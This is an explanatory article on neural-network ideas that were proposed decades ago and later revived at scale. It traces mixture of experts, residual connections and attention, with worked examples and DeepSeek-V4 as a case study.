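# Old neural network ideas revived at scale decades after they were proposed

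## What is a revived idea, and where do the old ideas sit in a modern model?

A revived idea, in the history of neural networks, is a published proposal that had little effect for years and then came into wide use, usually after later researchers had altered it and run it with far more data and computing power. Several parts of the largest AI models of 2026 have this history. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described a learning procedure that split a vowel-recognition task into subtasks, each easy enough for a very simple network. Some 34 years later, according to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight language model at the frontier was a mixture of experts. (A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the numbers that training produced.)

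### How a network learns

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Its nodes, loosely modelled on neurons, are arranged in layers. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum (often setting negative values to zero) and sends the outcome to the next layer. In an image model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the first layers may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training produces these detectors without a programmer writing them.

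Training means changing the weights so that the error shrinks. For example, a network might have a single weight, w = 2, which multiplies its input. For the input 3 it outputs 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the weight as −18, so the error falls as the weight rises. Gradient descent takes a small step down the slope, say 0.01 × 18, which brings the weight to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and the squared error about 6.05. The procedure then repeats with the next example. In a real network, the gradient is the list of these slopes, one for every weight.

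Finding that list is the hard part. Nudging each weight in turn to measure its effect would take a separate run of the network per weight, which is impractical with billions of weights. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one forward pass and one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer towards the input, reusing at each layer its results from the layer above. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2019), a history of his own group's work, credits the algorithm to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. Most of the field learned it from a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

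A plain feed-forward network takes an input of fixed size and passes it through once. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step. At each step it uses the same weights to combine the new input with a state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, and produce the next state. It can therefore handle a sentence of any length. However, everything the network retains has to fit into the state, and the steps have to run one after another, which suits modern chips badly. Recurrent networks of the 1980s also failed in practice to learn links between events many steps apart.

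The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, drops the step-by-step reading. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A History of Large Language Models* illustrates next-word training with a sentence by Virginia Woolf, "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things", which can also show how a transformer works. If, for simplicity, each word is one token and the model has read the first two, it looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. In every layer, an attention operation mixes useful information from earlier tokens into the vector for "freedom", and then a feed-forward network works on each vector separately. Both add their results to the vector rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector for "freedom" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns those scores into probabilities for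 the next token.

In training, the text supplies the correct token, "depends". The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, which is about 4.6 if the probability was 1 per cent and about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the whole text is known in advance, the model can process every position at once. In use, the model picks a token according to the probabilities it has computed, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

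### DeepSeek-V4, part by part

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, is a good example of a modern model because the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its parts in detail. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on about 33 trillion tokens. Moonshot, another Chinese company, unveiled a larger model in July, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). In September, DeepSeek (2026) cited tests that put its newer V4.1-Flash ahead of V4-Pro.

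The model's input layer is a table that holds a vector of 7,168 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens. That makes some 900 million weights, less than a thousandth of the model's total. The table uses an older idea, the distributed representation, which encodes an item as a pattern over many numbers so that similar items get similar patterns. Hinton and others wrote about it in the 1980s, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied it to language models in 2003.

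The vectors then go through 61 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. A residual connection links the layers by adding each layer's input to its output. The idea goes back through the image networks of 2015 to the LSTM, a recurrent network of the 1990s. V4-Pro uses a widened version called hyper-connections, which has four parallel streams instead of the one in earlier transformers.

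DeepSeek redesigned attention in V4-Pro to handle long texts of up to a million tokens. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one. V4-Pro works mostly from compressed summaries, and its layers alternate between two kinds. One kind condenses every 4 tokens into one entry and uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other condenses every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries, about 7,800 for a million-token text. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the memory for stored text that DeepSeek's previous model needed. The old idea here is comparing a query with stored items, though accounts differ on how old it is.

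The feed-forward part is the mixture of experts, and it contains most of the 1.6 trillion parameters. Each layer has 384 small networks, or experts, and a selection step picks 6 of them for each token. Each layer also has one shared expert that handles every token. The model therefore uses only 3 per cent of its weights for each token.

The model predicts the next token, and during training an extra module also predicts the one after it. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is mostly Muon, a 2024 method that uses a trick the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. After the main training phase, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them. This last step is called distillation, which Schmidhuber also traces to his 1991 work.

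V4-Pro does not use two of the six ideas whose history follows, so this walkthrough leaves them out. One is fast weights, a short-term memory made of weights that change while the network reads. It has returned under the name linear attention, and other developers have taken it up. The journalist 董 (2026), in *两个广东人的五次撞车，撞出最强开源双雄的底气？*, contrasts DeepSeek's sparse attention with the linear attention that Moonshot is pursuing. The other idea is the learned world model, a simulator that predicts what happens next, usually given an action. It is used mainly in game-playing programs, robotics and video.

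V4-Pro also uses ideas from the 2020s, including the hyper-connections, the compression schemes and Muon. Even the mixture of experts, which is 35 years old, caused problems for DeepSeek. The error repeatedly shot up during training, and the engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers. They found two remedies that worked, but wrote that the theory behind them remains an open question.

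### Three dates for one idea

How long an idea took to be adopted depends on the dates one picks. The first proposal is the earliest publication that contains the mechanism in recognisable form. The first success at large scale is the first system that used the mechanism to beat the established methods on a large, practical task. Standard use begins when most new models of the relevant kind include it.

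The length of the wait for convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, depends on which network counts as the breakthrough. From the 1980s, researchers trained them on small datasets. *A History of Large Language Models* dates the breakthrough to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an Edge essay on what held AI back, uses a 2014 network instead and gives a wait of 25 years, compared with 23 if AlexNet is used.

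The table gives the three dates for each of the six ideas. Each lag entry shows the time from the first proposal to the first large success and, after the slash, the time from the first proposal to standard use.

| Idea | First proposal | First success at large scale | Standard use | Lags in years | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | about 2025 | 26 / 34 | 20 to first success if IBM's Watson (2011) counts |
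| Residual connections | 1991 | 2015 | about 2017 | 24 / 26 | 18 to first success from the LSTM article of 1997 |
| Attention | 1991 | 2017 | about 2019 | 26 / 28 | 3 to first success from the translation networks of 2014 |
| Fast weights, as linear attention | 1991 | 2025 | not yet | 34 / – | Related proposals go back to the 1980s |
| Next-word prediction with learned word vectors | 2003 | early 2010s | about 2019 | about 10 / 16 | More than 25 to first success from the word vectors of 1986 |
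| Learned world models | 1990 | about 2020 | not yet | about 30 / – | Which system was the first real success |

According to Schmidhuber, four of the six starting dates come from the group he led in Munich. He dates residual connections to a 1991 diploma thesis by his student Sepp Hochreiter, although the LSTM, which used the principle, was not published in a journal until 1997. Much credit is at stake. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) opens with the claim that a paper on residual connections has become the most cited scientific article of the century.

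Accounts of when an idea began differ most for attention. Schmidhuber calls one of his 1991 designs an "unnormalized linear transformer", which would put the first kind of transformer 26 years ahead of the 2017 paper. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier sets out this dating in a reply and also asks for credit for the decades in between. Most other histories begin with translation networks of 2014. The same 1991 design is also the starting point for fast weights, so the rows for attention and fast weights are not independent cases of a revived idea.

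The later dates also need explaining. For the kind of mixture-of-experts layer that V4-Pro has, 2017 is a better date than 2011, because that was when Google researchers put thousands of experts inside a neural language model. Edge's essay counts Watson, the quiz-show winner of 2011, as a success for mixture of experts, but Watson was not a neural language model. The linear attention date is based on designs such as Moonshot's Kimi Linear, which *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) lists under 2025. The world-model date refers to a program that learned its own simulator of Go and chess and matched the best programs at both. The start of neural next-word prediction is less settled than the table suggests, since Schmidhuber points to a neural text model from his group in 1995.

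The lags to first success average 25 years at face value, or about 19 with the shorter counts for the first three rows. The lower average is close to the 18 years that Edge's essay finds for six famous advances between 1994 and 2015, so the wait is long even without accepting all of Schmidhuber's claims. The essay also finds that the dataset behind each advance had been available for less than three years on average, so a lack of data may explain the wait. Another possible explanation is a lack of computing power, since Schmidhuber estimates that computers in the early 1990s were about a million times slower per dollar than today's.

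### The question the pattern raises

If the parts of today's models were in print for decades before anyone could make much use of them, the parts still missing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be in print too. AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Some definitions require it to match the best experts, and others include physical work or the ability to learn a new job while doing it. Stricter definitions would probably make the list of missing parts longer.

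Edge's essay is an early statement of the hopeful answer, proposing that key algorithms often go unused in the literature until large datasets reveal their value and someone adapts them to current hardware. It suggests that the algorithms needed to pass standardised examinations might already exist. Machines later passed such examinations using the transformer, which appeared after the essay's last example. Whether that confirms or refutes the suggestion depends on the disputed row of the table, since readers who date attention to 1991 will call the transformer a revival, while those who date it to 2014 will call it mostly new.

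People also disagree about what is missing. Among other things, DeepSeek's engineers hope to explore online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use. Schmidhuber holds that AGI will need something closer to a recurrent network, which he compares to a general computer, than to a feed-forward network, which he compares to a pocket calculator. Recurrent networks predate the transformer, so if he is right, at least one missing part is an old idea.

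However, every idea in the table succeeded, or at least came back, as did the six advances in Edge's essay. Averaging over them shows how long successful old ideas had to wait, but not how many old ideas will work. To estimate that, one would also have to count the proposals that researchers retried with modern data and hardware and then dropped.

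## How did mixture of experts get from 1991 to today's largest models?

In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues proposed mixture of experts as a way to divide a task among small networks, with every expert running on every input. Developers now use the idea to save computation by building a very large model and running only a small part of it for each token.

### Experts that compete

The problem in 1991 was interference. When a single network learns several subtasks by backpropagation, weight changes that help with one subtask can spoil another, so learning is slow and the network does poorly on new cases. Jacobs and colleagues replaced the single network with several small ones, the experts, and added a gating network that receives the same input and gives each expert a weight. The gating network computes a score x_i for each expert i and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

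p_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1.

Earlier versions of the idea blended the experts' outputs according to these weights and measured the error of the blend. This makes the experts cooperate, in the sense that each one learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, and many experts end up contributing to every case. Jacobs and colleagues wanted one expert per case. They treated each expert's output as a complete answer and used this loss:

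E = −log Σ_i p_i · exp(−½‖d − o_i‖²)

Here d is the right output and o_i is the output of expert i. The exponential is proportional to the likelihood of the right output under a bell curve centred on the expert's answer. It equals 1 when the answer is perfect and shrinks quickly as the answer moves away from d. The loss is small if one good expert has a large weight, whatever the other experts produce.

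Suppose the right output is 1, expert A outputs 2, expert B outputs −1, and each has a gate weight of 0.5. The blend of 0.5 is too low, so the earlier loss pushes both outputs up, even though A's is already too high. Under the new loss, A's likelihood is exp(−½ × 1²) = 0.61 and B's is exp(−½ × 2²) = 0.14. Multiplying by the gate weights gives 0.30 and 0.07, which sum to 0.37, so the loss is −log 0.37, or about 0.99. A accounts for 82 per cent of the sum and B for 18 per cent.

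Training scales each expert's correction by these shares. The gradient pulls A down towards 1 with a strength of 0.82 × 1 = 0.82, and B up with a strength of 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. It also moves the gate weights towards 0.82 and 0.18. If the gate weights reached those values before either expert changed, A's share would rise to 95 per cent. A simpler loss, the gate-weighted average of the two squared errors, also has the experts answer separately, but here it would push B twice as hard as A because B is further off. The loss with the logarithm pushes A harder than B, so the better expert adapts faster and comes to handle the case.

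### The vowel experiment and its rerun

The 1991 test used recordings of 75 men, women and children saying words such as "heed" and "hid". Each system had to tell apart four vowels, which form two overlapping pairs, using the frequencies of each vowel's first two formants (resonances of the vocal tract). Each expert could draw only one straight line across the plane of the two formants. Jacobs and colleagues trained on 50 speakers and tested on the other 25. They ran each system 25 times, stopping each run when the average squared error on the training data reached 0.08.

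Mixtures of four and eight experts needed an average of 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data, while ordinary networks with roughly as many parameters needed 2,209 and 2,435. All four systems classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, so the mixtures trained faster but were no more accurate. In every run, all but two or three experts had gate weights of practically zero and so contributed almost nothing, which the paper presents as a tendency to use as few experts as the problem needs.

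The mixture was also more accurate on a harder task. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton used ten vowels and the same two formants. On speakers outside the training set, the mixture had an error rate of 15.1 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent for a single network. The mixtures started with more parameters than the single networks, although most experts again dropped out during training.

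A 2026 rerun of the four-vowel task, *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, got nearly the opposite of the 1991 result. Four experts averaged 92.8 per cent test accuracy over five runs, against 90.1 per cent for a single network with the same 60 parameters. But the mixture took about 22 passes to reach 90 per cent, while the single network took about 12. Two of the experts divided the work sensibly, one covering the front vowels and the other the back vowels, while the remaining two did nothing.

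Jacobs and colleagues used two formants and linear experts, as the rerun did. The rerun's notes wrongly say that the original used a sound spectrum of about 100 numbers and experts with some 50 hidden units each, and they attribute the missing speed-up mainly to the rerun's much smaller input. But the rerun differed in other ways. It measured speed by test accuracy, where the original used training error, and updated the weights about 15 times per pass instead of once. It also used a loss designed for classification, a different split of speakers, and a single network with 8 hidden units instead of 6 or 12. Any of these differences might explain the result. In both experiments the gate found a natural division of the vowels without being told what it was, but the speed advantage looks much less robust.

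### Running only a few experts

If the gate gives nearly all the weight to one expert, computing the others is wasteful. Skipping them would let a model have many more parameters for the same amount of computation, an approach known as conditional computation. David Eigen and colleagues suggested this in a 2013 paper, which also made the mixture a layer that could be repeated within a deep network, rather than a complete model.

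In practice, the savings in computation were hard to get. Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program, and they work efficiently only on large batches. If 4 of 1,000 experts run on each example, the average expert receives 0.4 per cent of the batch. When experts are spread over many machines, their inputs must also be sent over slow network links. Researchers had also been testing conditional computation on datasets of at most 600,000 images, too few to train billions of parameters.

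Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues addressed these obstacles together in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Hinton was a co-author, as he had been in 1991. The team placed a layer of up to 131,072 experts between two LSTM layers and combined batches from many machines so that each expert had enough examples to work on.

Their gate computes a score for every expert, adds random noise, keeps the k highest scores and applies the softmax to those alone. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, the first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and the others do not run. The layer outputs the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. The 1991 paper had argued against this kind of blend. The gate also drops the competitive loss and instead uses the cut-off at k to limit how many experts run.

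Idle experts had not been a problem in 1991, but now they were. An expert that gets more examples early on improves faster, so the gate selects it more often, and soon a few experts handle all the examples while the rest just take up memory. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use. It adds up each expert's gate weights over a batch, divides the standard deviation of these sums by their mean, and squares the result. For four experts with equal sums the penalty is 0, and if one expert has all the weight it is 3. A second penalty evens out the number of examples each expert receives. Gradient descent can't work on this count directly because it changes in jumps, so the method uses the noise to turn the count into a smooth probability.

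Adding both penalties cut the load on the busiest of the 256 experts from almost 18 times the average to 1.14 times. It also lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 39.8 to 35.6.

The best earlier model on the same collection of news text had a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes and used 151 million multiply-and-add operations per word. A mixture of experts with 4.3 billion parameters reached 34.1 with 8.9 million operations per word, about 6 per cent as many. On a larger collection of 100 billion words, perplexity kept falling up to 65,536 experts, where it was 39 per cent below that of an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation per word, but it rose when more experts were added. On the smaller collection, the gains levelled off much earlier, at about a billion parameters, so the method needed a great deal of data as well as fast hardware.

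### From one expert per token to 384 small ones

Developers adapted the design to transformers by replacing feed-forward layers with mixtures of experts, then kept changing the number and size of the experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Google's GShard ran two experts per token in 2020, that Google's Switch Transformer cut this to one, and that later work found two did better. One-expert routing also did worse in the paper's own experiments. This may be because the router can't correct its scores by directly comparing experts when only one runs.

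In 2024, DeepSeek made the experts smaller and ran more of them. Cutting each expert into four and running four times as many leaves the arithmetic per token unchanged but gives the router far more combinations, with about 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 experts from 64, compared with 120 ways to pick 2 from 16. DeepSeek also added the shared experts, which are meant to hold what all inputs need. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical case for shared experts, which is that once one has learned the common pattern, the routed experts only have to learn what differs locally.

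Experiments disagree about whether shared experts help. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ant Group's Ling team, found that one shared expert was best for large training runs, but Li and colleagues found that adding one either made no difference or did harm. The size of the shared experts can't fully explain the disagreement. Some of those Li and colleagues tested took up to half of the active computation, compared with about 8 per cent in the Ling team's best setting for large runs, but Li and colleagues saw no benefit at 12.5 per cent either. Both teams consider the use of shared experts a minor choice compared with the number and size of the experts.

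The method for balancing load across experts has also changed. A penalty in the loss competes with the goal of predicting text, and developers have to tune its strength. DeepSeek now does most of the balancing with bias terms. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, and after each training step the system slightly lowers the biases of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. V4-Pro changes the biases in steps of 0.001 and keeps only a very weak penalty, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Its first three layers use a fixed formula instead of learned routing, assigning experts by the token's identity.

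Learned routing also contributed to the training problems DeepSeek reported with V4. DeepSeek addressed them by selecting experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, which breaks a feedback loop between the router and the rest of the network, and by capping extreme values inside the experts.

Older variants are coming back too. In 1994 Jordan and Jacobs proposed a hierarchy in which one gate chooses among groups of experts and further gates choose within those groups. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar model in which one router picks columns of experts and another picks experts inside those columns.

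### What the extra parameters buy

V4-Pro's dimensions show how far a mixture of experts separates a model's size from the computation needed per token. Each expert has about 66 million weights, in three tables of 7,168 by 3,072. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. But each token passes through only 7 experts per layer, or about 28 billion weights in total. The other 21 billion or so active parameters are mostly in attention, which runs in full for every token.

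If DeepSeek doubled the number of routed experts in V4-Pro to 768, the model would grow to more than 3 trillion parameters. The only extra computation per token would be 384 more router scores in each layer, which use about 2.75 million weights, far fewer than a single expert has. But the larger model would need much more memory. Even at four bits per weight, the existing routed experts take up nearly 800 gigabytes, and all of them have to be accessible because any token might be routed to any expert.

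Other recent models make a similar trade-off. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the figures for the largest model from the French company Mistral. The table compares that model with three DeepSeek models and a small model that the Ling team built to test its predictions.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
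|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

Inactive parameters are worth less than active ones, and scaling laws estimate how much less. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and fitted a law for what they call efficiency leverage (EL), the computation a dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token) needs divided by what a mixture needs to reach the same loss:

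EL = Â^(α − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²), with α = 1.23 − 0.0761 log C

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. G is the granularity, which rises as the experts get smaller. Â is the share of experts that run on each token plus about 0.016. For 10²² operations, a share of 3.1 per cent and a granularity of 12, the exponent is −0.65 and the leverage is 0.047^−0.65, or about 7.2. This calculation takes the logarithm of C to base 10 and that of G to base 2, which reproduces the published figures. At 10²⁰ operations the same design would save a factor of only 4.6, so mixtures save more computation in larger runs. Because of the added 0.016, savings level off at roughly 14-fold for 10²² operations as the active share approaches zero.

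The Ling team checked the prediction with Ling-mini-beta. Trained on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which needed more than seven times the computation. However, the law covers only arithmetic, not memory or the traffic between machines. The best granularity in these experiments was 8 to 12, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's works out to 4.7, so its experts are larger than the optimum under the law.

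Researchers found diminishing returns in 2022 as models grew, but that view changed in 2024 when others also varied the amount of data and the size of the experts, according to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that sparser models reached a lower loss at all five computing budgets it examined, with up to 98 per cent of the weights inactive by its measure. In over 2,000 training runs, Li and colleagues saw steady improvement as the ratio of total to active expert weights rose to 128, the highest they tried.

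In the same experiments, the smallest mixtures, with 10 or 20 million active parameters, consistently failed to beat dense networks on the standard amount of data. Follow-up runs suggest that they needed more data to catch up. A researcher who tried sparse mixtures on language in the 1990s would therefore probably have seen no benefit. Li and colleagues also split dense layers into two, four or eight parts without adding parameters and kept every part running, in some cases with learned weights for the parts. This made performance worse. In language models, dividing the network does not seem to help by itself, although it was the whole point in 1991. The gain comes from the parameters that division makes it possible to add without a matching increase in computation.

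### What the experts specialise in

Experts in large models do not divide up subjects such as medicine and French as neatly as the vowel experts split front vowels from back ones. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a second network to break a model's internal activity into narrow features, each tied to a recognisable kind of text. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it and grouped them by meaning. If each expert had a single subject, its features would all fall into one group. They fell into 11.3 groups on average in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, an open research model. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts have only a weak theme.

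Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why experts don't specialise neatly by subject. First, a layer has far fewer experts than there are kinds of text, so each expert has to handle several kinds, and unrelated kinds interfere less because they rarely occur together. Second, the balancing rule spreads each training batch's tokens evenly over all experts, so when a batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to split each one up. If the second reason is right, the rule that made sparse mixtures work in 2017 also weakened the specialisation that the 1991 design was meant to produce.

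Other studies disagree about how far experts specialise. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) identifies a "standing committee" of experts that the router favours in more than 80 per cent of subject areas. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which need not match human categories. By contrast, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found clear meanings in individual experts, and when the same word appeared in different contexts, 86 per cent of the experts it was sent to were different. Those experts were of the simplest possible kind, though, so each had less room for unrelated functions.

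Looking inside the experts can reconcile the rival findings. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the individual neurons in six models by how much they contributed to different kinds of text, such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of the same kind had 58 to 74 per cent of their highest-ranked neurons (the top 6 per cent) in common, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples of different kinds. Most neurons specific to one kind of text sat in 13 to 23 per cent of the experts, and the router favoured these experts for that kind of text. The same experts also served other subjects, so the pattern is blurred at the level of whole experts. When Zhou and colleagues used the ranking to remove a quarter of the neurons, the models kept 91 to 98 per cent of their performance on average.

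## How did a repair for recurrent networks make very deep networks trainable?

V4-Pro applies 122 operations in sequence to each token, two in each of its 61 layers. In early 2015 the leading image networks had 16 to 30 layers, and simply adding more tended to make them worse. A path that carries a signal through the network unchanged solved this problem. Sepp Hochreiter had worked out the principle in 1991 for recurrent networks, where the obstacle was the number of time steps rather than layers.

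### Why the error signal fades

Suppose the state of a recurrent network is a single number s, which the network updates with the rule

s_t = f(w · s_{t−1} + u · x_t)

Here x_t is the new input, w and u are weights, and f is the simple function that each node applies to its sum. A small change in s_{t−1} changes s_t by w · f′ times as much, where f′ is the slope of f at that point. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this factor at each step back in time.

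If the factor is 0.9, 100 steps shrink the signal to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of its original size. This is called the vanishing gradient. If the factor is 1.1, 100 steps multiply the signal by almost 14,000, which is called the exploding gradient. Networks of the 1980s often used the logistic function for f, and its slope never exceeds 0.25. With w = 1, ten steps then leave less than a millionth of the signal. The network still gets a usable gradient from the last few steps, so it learns links between neighbouring events but almost none between distant ones. With many nodes the factor becomes a matrix, but long products of matrices shrink or grow in much the same way.

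Hochreiter analysed this in his diploma thesis. According to the encyclopedia article *Residual neural network*, he argued that it explained why the recurrent networks of the time did not work on long sequences.

### A memory cell with a weight of exactly 1

To keep the signal constant, w · f′ has to equal 1 at every step and for every state. The slope of f must therefore be the same everywhere, which makes f a straight line. The simplest choice is f(s) = s with w = 1, which gives a unit that carries its previous value forward unchanged and adds any new input to it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later named this the constant error carousel.

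On its own, such a unit is a poor memory, because every input gets added to it, relevant or not. Their LSTM of 1997 puts gates around it:

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t
h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The cell content c is the carousel. The input gate i, a learned number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the new candidate content g enters the cell. The output gate o controls how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. If i stays near 0 for 100 steps, the content survives intact. The error signal keeps its full strength on the direct path from c_t back to c_{t−1}.

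This version had no way to empty a cell. On a continuous stream with no marked beginnings and ends, the content could grow without limit. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins therefore added a forget gate in 1999, with a journal version in 2000:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

(Here f_t is the gate's value, not the function f above.) The gate also makes the signal fade again. A gate value of 0.99 leaves 37 per cent of the signal after 100 steps, and a value of 0.9 leaves the same 0.00003 as before. Gers and colleagues therefore started training with the gates biased towards keeping content, so that the network could learn long-range links first and learn to forget afterwards.

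### From time steps to layers

A recurrent network that runs for 100 steps amounts to a 100-layer network whose layers share the same weights. In a deep feed-forward network each layer has its own weights, but backpropagation still multiplies one factor per layer. In May 2015, *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) applied the LSTM's gates between layers instead of between time steps. Seven months later, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft Research, presented a design without gates, which became known as ResNet. In the table, x is a layer's input and y is its output.

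| Design | Update | Factor on the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1997 | c_t = c_{t−1} + i · g | 1 |
| LSTM with forget gate, about 2000 | c_t = f · c_{t−1} + i · g | f |
| Highway layer, May 2015 | y = T · H(x) + (1 − T) · x | 1 − T |
| Residual layer, December 2015 | y = F(x) + x | 1 |

H and F stand for the layer's ordinary computation. T is the highway layer's transform gate, which depends on the input. The highway layer behaves like a plain one when T = 1 and copies its input when T = 0.

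The slope of a residual layer is 1 + F′(x). For two layers in a row the slopes multiply to

(1 + F′₁)(1 + F′₂) = 1 + F′₁ + F′₂ + F′₁F′₂

and however many layers follow, the expansion always contains a term of 1. If F′ is 0.01 in each of 100 layers, a plain network passes back 0.01^100 of the error signal, which is nothing, while the residual network passes back 1.01^100, or 2.7 times the signal. The added x does not protect against explosion, since an F′ of 0.1 in every layer would give 1.1^100, again almost 14,000. Normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, helps here. At the start of training it shrinks each correction relative to the direct path, by a factor of roughly the square root of the depth, so a new residual network behaves much like a shallow one.

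In a highway network, the gates determine how much of the signal stays on the direct path. Each gate is T = σ(W·x + b), where σ is the logistic function. Srivastava and colleagues started the bias b at a negative value, a trick they credit to Gers's work on the LSTM. If W·x is zero, a bias of −3 gives T = 0.047, and about 0.8 per cent of the signal remains on the direct path after 100 layers, compared with about half for a bias of −5.

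They compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits, keeping the number of parameters roughly equal and giving each 40 random searches for good training settings. Only the plain networks got much worse with depth. The 100-layer highway network only matched the training error of the 10-layer plain one, so the experiment showed that very deep networks could be trained, but not that the extra depth was useful. On small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), a 19-layer highway network classified 92.2 per cent of test images correctly. An earlier network of the same depth had reached 91.6 per cent, but it had to be trained in two stages with help from an already trained teacher network.

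### Plain networks that got worse with depth

Kaiming He and colleagues started from the observation that adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. A 34-layer network should be able to do at least as well as a trained 18-layer one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input through unchanged. But on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, the plain 18-layer network put the wrong label first on 27.9 per cent of validation images and the plain 34-layer network on 28.5 per cent. The deeper network also had the higher error on the training images, so overfitting (memorising the training examples) was not the cause. Training three times as long did not fix the problem.

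Gradient descent evidently has trouble making a stack of nonlinear layers copy its input. A residual layer can be trained to do this by pushing its weights towards zero. With shortcuts around every pair of layers, which added no parameters, the deeper network now performed better. The 34-layer network had an error of 25.0 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for the 18-layer one.

The largest network had 152 layers, eight times as many as the 19-layer VGG network, but needed less arithmetic per image (11.3 billion operations against 19.6 billion). The contest's usual measure of error was the share of images whose correct label was not among a model's five best guesses. The 152-layer network had an error of 4.5 per cent on the validation images. Six residual networks combined had an error of 3.57 per cent on the test images and won the 2015 contest. Google's 2014 entry had an error of 6.7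 per cent.

The gains from depth had a limit. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network had a test error of 6.4 per cent, while a 1,202-layer network had 7.9 per cent, although its training error was below 0.1 per cent. The shortcuts had made the 1,202-layer network trainable, but it was too large for a training set of 50,000 small images.

He and colleagues thought it unlikely that ResNet worked by curing the vanishing gradient in deep networks. Their plain networks already used batch normalisation, and the measured gradients had a healthy size at every depth. They suspected instead that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, and left the reason open. If they were right, an idea designed to fix vanishing gradients in recurrent networks also solved a different problem in very deep ones.

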